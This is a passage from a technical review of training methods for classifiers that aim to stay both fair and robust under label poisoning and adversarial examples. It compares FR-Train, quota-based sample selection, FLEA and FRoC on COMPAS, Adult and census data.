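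Rivas and Frank did not attack a model trained with a parity constraint but without adversarial training, and they name this as a missing control. It is therefore unknown whether parity would have made their models more vulnerable without that protection. Until someone runs that test, a developer who adds a fairness constraint should remeasure accuracy under attack separately for each group.

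## Training methods that aim at both

A training method cannot reliably distinguish a rare but genuine example from a corrupted one by its loss alone. Researchers have tried supplementing the loss with a small clean dataset, an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and comparisons between several data sources. Other methods deal with adversarial examples, where the training data is clean and the developer needs to know what kind of attack to expect.

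### A small clean dataset

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, trained a classifier alongside two other models, called discriminators. The method needs a small set of examples whose labels the developer trusts. Training repeats these steps:

1. The classifier predicts a label for each training example.
2. The fairness discriminator tries to guess each person's protected attribute from the prediction alone. If it can do no better than chance, the predictions satisfy demographic parity.
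3. The robustness discriminator looks at a person's features, protected attribute and label, and tries to guess which dataset they came from. For training examples the label is the classifier's prediction, and for clean examples it is the trusted label.
4. The classifier changes its parameters to fit the training labels while making both discriminators fail.

The classifier minimises

$$L_1+\lambda_1L_2+\lambda_2L_3$$

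where $L_1$ is the ordinary loss, and $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how well the fairness and robustness discriminators do. Later in training, examples that look more like the clean set also get more weight.

To test the method, Roh and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, all for people of one sex, choosing the flips that would damage accuracy most. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's, where 1 means equal rates. Adversarial debiasing uses only a fairness discriminator, and label bias correction reweights examples to make the model fairer.

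| Method | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, poisoned | Adult, clean | Adult, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.4 / 0.465 | 63.1 / 0.454 | 84.7 / 0.328 | 81.9 / 0.189 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 68.0 / 0.846 | 57.0 / 0.813 | 76.7 / 0.850 | 56.3 / 0.755 |
| Label bias correction | 67.1 / 0.866 | 67.1 / 0.838 | 82.5 / 0.825 | 79.2 / 0.760 |
| FR-Train | 67.6 / 0.838 | 67.0 / 0.846 | 82.4 / 0.828 | 80.9 / 0.847 |

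Poisoning lowered FR-Train's accuracy by at most 1.5 points, compared with 11 and 20 points for adversarial debiasing. On clean data, FR-Train was 2.3 points less accurate than logistic regression on Adult and no less accurate on COMPAS. Its advantage on COMPAS is uncertain because, over ten further runs with poisoned data, it averaged 65.3% accuracy and a ratio of 0.827, both slightly worse than label bias correction's results. Label bias correction also needs no clean data.

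FR-Train's errors also differed greatly between women and men, even though it came close to demographic parity. The paper's counts for poisoned Adult show that it made positive predictions for 16.8% of women and 14.2% of men, but correctly identified 71% of high-earning women and only 37% of high-earning men. Rivas and Frank found the same kind of reversal when they tightened their parity budget. FR-Train's worst-group accuracy is 37% if the groups are combinations of sex and income. Two methods that first reweighted the data to reduce the poison's influence and then trained for parity did worse, at 14% and 21%.

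### How clean the reference set has to be

Roh and colleagues got the clean labels for these tests by paying online workers 3 cents an answer to judge from a person's record whether that person would reoffend or had a high income. Each label averaged up to 11 answers. The workers were about as accurate as a logistic regression model, which classified 65.9% of people in COMPAS correctly, so roughly a third of their COMPAS labels were probably wrong. Replacing the workers' labels with the true ones raised FR-Train's accuracy only from 67.0% to 67.4%.

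Errors chosen by an attacker are much more damaging. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) flipped 10% of the labels in both the training data and the clean set. FR-Train's accuracy on COMPAS fell from 62.0% to 50.2%, but its fairness gap hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only fairness would have missed the failure.

The clean set also needs enough examples from the minority. Otherwise, the robustness discriminator can classify the minority's training examples as "not from the clean set" even when their labels are correct. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the training data but 1% of a clean set that is a twentieth the size of the training data. An ideal discriminator would then give the group's members about a fifth of the score it gives other people, and FR-Train uses this score to set weights. A clean set balanced by group would avoid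 this. Roh and colleagues did not test a clean set that lacked a minority, so how much harm it would do is unknown.

FR-Train also relies on the recorded protected attributes. When Jo and colleagues changed these for 3.2% of the people in a synthetic dataset, FR-Train's gap in true-positive rates grew from 0.03 to 0.08. The gap for the method of Celis and colleagues grew from 0.06 to 0.19, the same as for a model trained without a fairness constraint. FR-Train kept about two thirds of its improvement over that model despite the attack.

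### A known share of wrong labels

Many defences against label noise keep the examples with the lowest loss. Roh and colleagues found that in COMPAS, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and outcome had the highest average loss throughout training. Such a defence would therefore discard a larger share of that group than of the others.

Their alternative needs no clean examples, but it assumes that the developer knows the share $\tau$ of labels that are correct. It also sets a quota for each group, which limits the group's share of the selected examples with a given label. Each round of training has four steps:

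1. Sort all examples from lowest to highest loss.
2. Go down the list and select each example unless the selection already contains a share $\tau$ of the data or the example's group has reached its quota.
3. Train on the selected examples, giving extra weight to any group that did not fill its quota.
4. Compare the average losses of groups with the same label, and raise the quota of the group with the higher loss.

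The quotas stop easy majority examples from taking all the places. Once the majority has filled its quota, the remaining places go to examples from small groups, so a minority example can be selected even if its loss is high.

The table shows results with 10% of labels flipped. Accuracy is in per cent, and the gap is the largest difference between a group's true-positive or false-positive rate and the overall rate.

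| Method | Synthetic data, accuracy | Synthetic data, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66.5 | 0.557 | 50.3 | 0.123 |
| Lowest-loss filter | 71.6 | 0.424 | 53.6 | 0.145 |
| Selection with quotas | 72.7 | 0.064 | 52.1 | 0.044 |
| FR-Train | 72.2 | 0.078 | 62.0 | 0.074 |

On the synthetic data, selection with quotas did slightly better than FR-Train without using any clean examples. The COMPAS result is much less impressive, because always guessing the more common label is right about 53% of the time on this dataset and is perfectly fair. A small fairness gap at 52.1% accuracy therefore means little. The quotas and weights also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points compared with the lowest-loss filter.

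Most of the improvement in fairness on the synthetic data came from the weights. The gap was 0.233 without the weights and 0.070 without the quotas. The weights could also help an attacker, because they give extra influence to any poison that survives the selection in an underfilled group. If poisoned examples outnumber genuine ones in a small group, the model may fit the poison, which would then have a lower loss than the genuine examples.

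Sorting by loss also cannot detect Jo and colleagues' attack, because changing a protected attribute that the model does not use does not change any example's loss. Roh and colleagues limit their claims to wrong labels and did not test the method against this attack.

### Several data sources

Sometimes the data comes from several hospitals, companies or regions. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, use the differences between such sources to find the corrupted ones. The method filters out whole sources and then trains any fair learner on the rest. It compares two sources in three ways:

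- **Discrepancy** is the largest difference between the error rates that any one classifier has on the two sources.
- **Disparity** is the largest difference between the demographic-parity gaps that any one classifier has on them, taking into account which group each gap favours.
- **Disbalance** is the difference between the shares of the two sources that belong to a given protected group.

For sources $S_1$ and $S_2$, the disparity is

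$$\sup_h\big|\Gamma_{S_1}(h)-\Gamma_{S_2}(h)\big|$$

where $\Gamma_S(h)$ is the demographic-parity gap of classifier $h$ on source $S$. FLEA estimates this by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute on one source and its opposite on the other. It then filters the sources in three steps:

1. Add the three measures to get a distance between each pair of sources.
2. Give each source a score equal to the distance it needs to reach just over half of all sources, counting itself.
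3. Keep the sources with the lowest scores, again just over half, and merge their data.

Suppose three of five lenders are honest and two send data corrupted in the same way. Lenders of the same kind are 0.1 apart, and an honest lender is 0.6 from a corrupted one. Each lender's score is the distance needed to include three sources, counting itself. Honest lenders score 0.1 and corrupted lenders score 0.6, so FLEA removes the corrupted ones. If three of the five were corrupted instead, the scores would reverse and FLEA would keep only the corrupted data. No method can solve this case in general without further information.

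Iofinova and colleagues prove that if more than half the sources are clean and come from the same distribution, then with enough data the merged set gives accurate estimates of every classifier's error and demographic-parity gap. This holds whatever the attacker does to the other sources. The result is consistent with the impossibility results for malicious noise because the learner knows which examples came from the same source. Merging the sources before filtering would lose that information.

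The experiments treated the unreliable sources in eleven ways, including leaving them unchanged. The table gives the worst accuracy, in per cent, and the worst demographic-parity gap between men and women, in percentage points. The last column shows results for an idealized fair learner that is given a list of the clean sources.

| Data | Corrupted sources | No filter | FLEA | Clean sources only |
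|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 5 | 66.2 / 22.4 | 70.2 / 2.1 | 70.3 / 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 63.1 / 21.1 | 65.9 / 5.5 | 66.2 / 3.8 |
| German credit | 2 of 5 | 58.0 / 21.3 | 65.9 / 6.6 | 67.3 / 5.6 |
| US census | 20 of 51 | 71.2 / 26.6 | 75.3 / 0.6 | 75.3 / 0.3 |
| US census | 25 of 51 | 58.2 / 26.1 | 74.0 / 5.8 | 75.1 / 0.4 |

FLEA came within 1.4 points of the ideal learner's accuracy on all these datasets. It did worse when 25 of the 51 census sources were corrupted, probably because ordinary differences between states made the last few bad sources hard to identify.

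This is the strongest evidence that a method can protect both accuracy and fairness from poisoning, but little of it applies to small minorities. Men and women are both large groups. When clean sources differ from one another, the theorem requires the smaller group's share of the population to be more than 18 times $\eta$, the amount by which a clean source may differ from the population. For a 5% minority, any kind of person's share of a clean source would have to be within about 0.28 percentage points of their share of the population, and real hospitals would rarely be that similar.

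FLEA may also remove a clean source because it serves a minority. If 60% of one clinic's patients belong to a group that makes up 5% elsewhere, the disbalance alone is 0.55. With the recommended settings, FLEA keeps only 3 of 5 sources or 26 of 51 even when all are clean, so it is likely to drop an unusual clinic. FLEA's guarantee covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Clean training data and a known attack

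*Towards Fair and Robust Classification*, by Sun, Wu and colleagues, combines demographic parity with resistance to adversarial examples. They first tried pursuing the two goals in sequence. Adversarial training made fair models less fair, and fairness methods that change the training data had little effect once it contained adversarial examples. The adversarial examples preserved the original correlation between protected attribute and label, which was as high as 0.85, so adding them restored the bias that the fairness step was meant to remove.

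The first method, FRoC-In, trains for fairness and robustness at once. It generates adversarial examples from the current model, then minimises the ordinary loss plus penalties for the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities and for the loss on the adversarial examples. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell by at most 4.2%, even at settings with robust accuracy as high as 83% or a parity gap as low as 0.009.

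FRoC-Pre changes the training data instead, for developers who cannot change how the final model trains. It repeats these steps until a stand-in model is fair and robust enough:

1. Train the stand-in model and measure its parity gap and robust accuracy.
2. If the gap is too large, estimate how flipping each label would affect fairness and accuracy, and flip the most useful ones.
3. If robust accuracy is too low, add the adversarial examples that should affect ordinary accuracy least.

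Accuracy fell more, by up to 7.5% on Adult and 10.3% on COMPAS. On COMPAS the method flipped 17.1% of the labels. That is more than the 10% that Roh and colleagues flipped to simulate an attack, so a later label-noise filter might undo the fairness gains. The method also depends on a good stand-in for the final model. When a logistic regression stood in for a neural network, the network usually missed at least one of the two targets.

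Both methods assume that the training data is trustworthy and have no step for distinguishing poisoned examples from minority examples. Sun and colleagues tested only two gradient-based attacks, both weaker than AutoAttack.

### Measuring fairness and attack success together

None of these four papers reports both worst-group accuracy and the success rate of a targeted or backdoor attack. They report average accuracy and a fairness gap instead. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy and attack success together in 2025, but to test existing methods, not to propose a new one. Some recent methods use clean minority examples to set training weights, but their results described earlier cover only random label errors.

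Important joint tests are still missing, though nobody seems to have counted how often researchers run them. *Adversarial Bias* leaves attacks on fairness-trained models to future work. *Fairis* measures fairness under attack but lacks a comparison with FairTrade, a federated method that searches for good compromises between accuracy and fairness. *Fairis* calls this its most important missing experiment. In earlier tests on the Adult dataset with one malicious client, Kasyap and colleagues found a demographic-parity gap of 0.049 under FairTrade and 0.442 under FairFed, the main fairness-aware baseline in *Fairis*.
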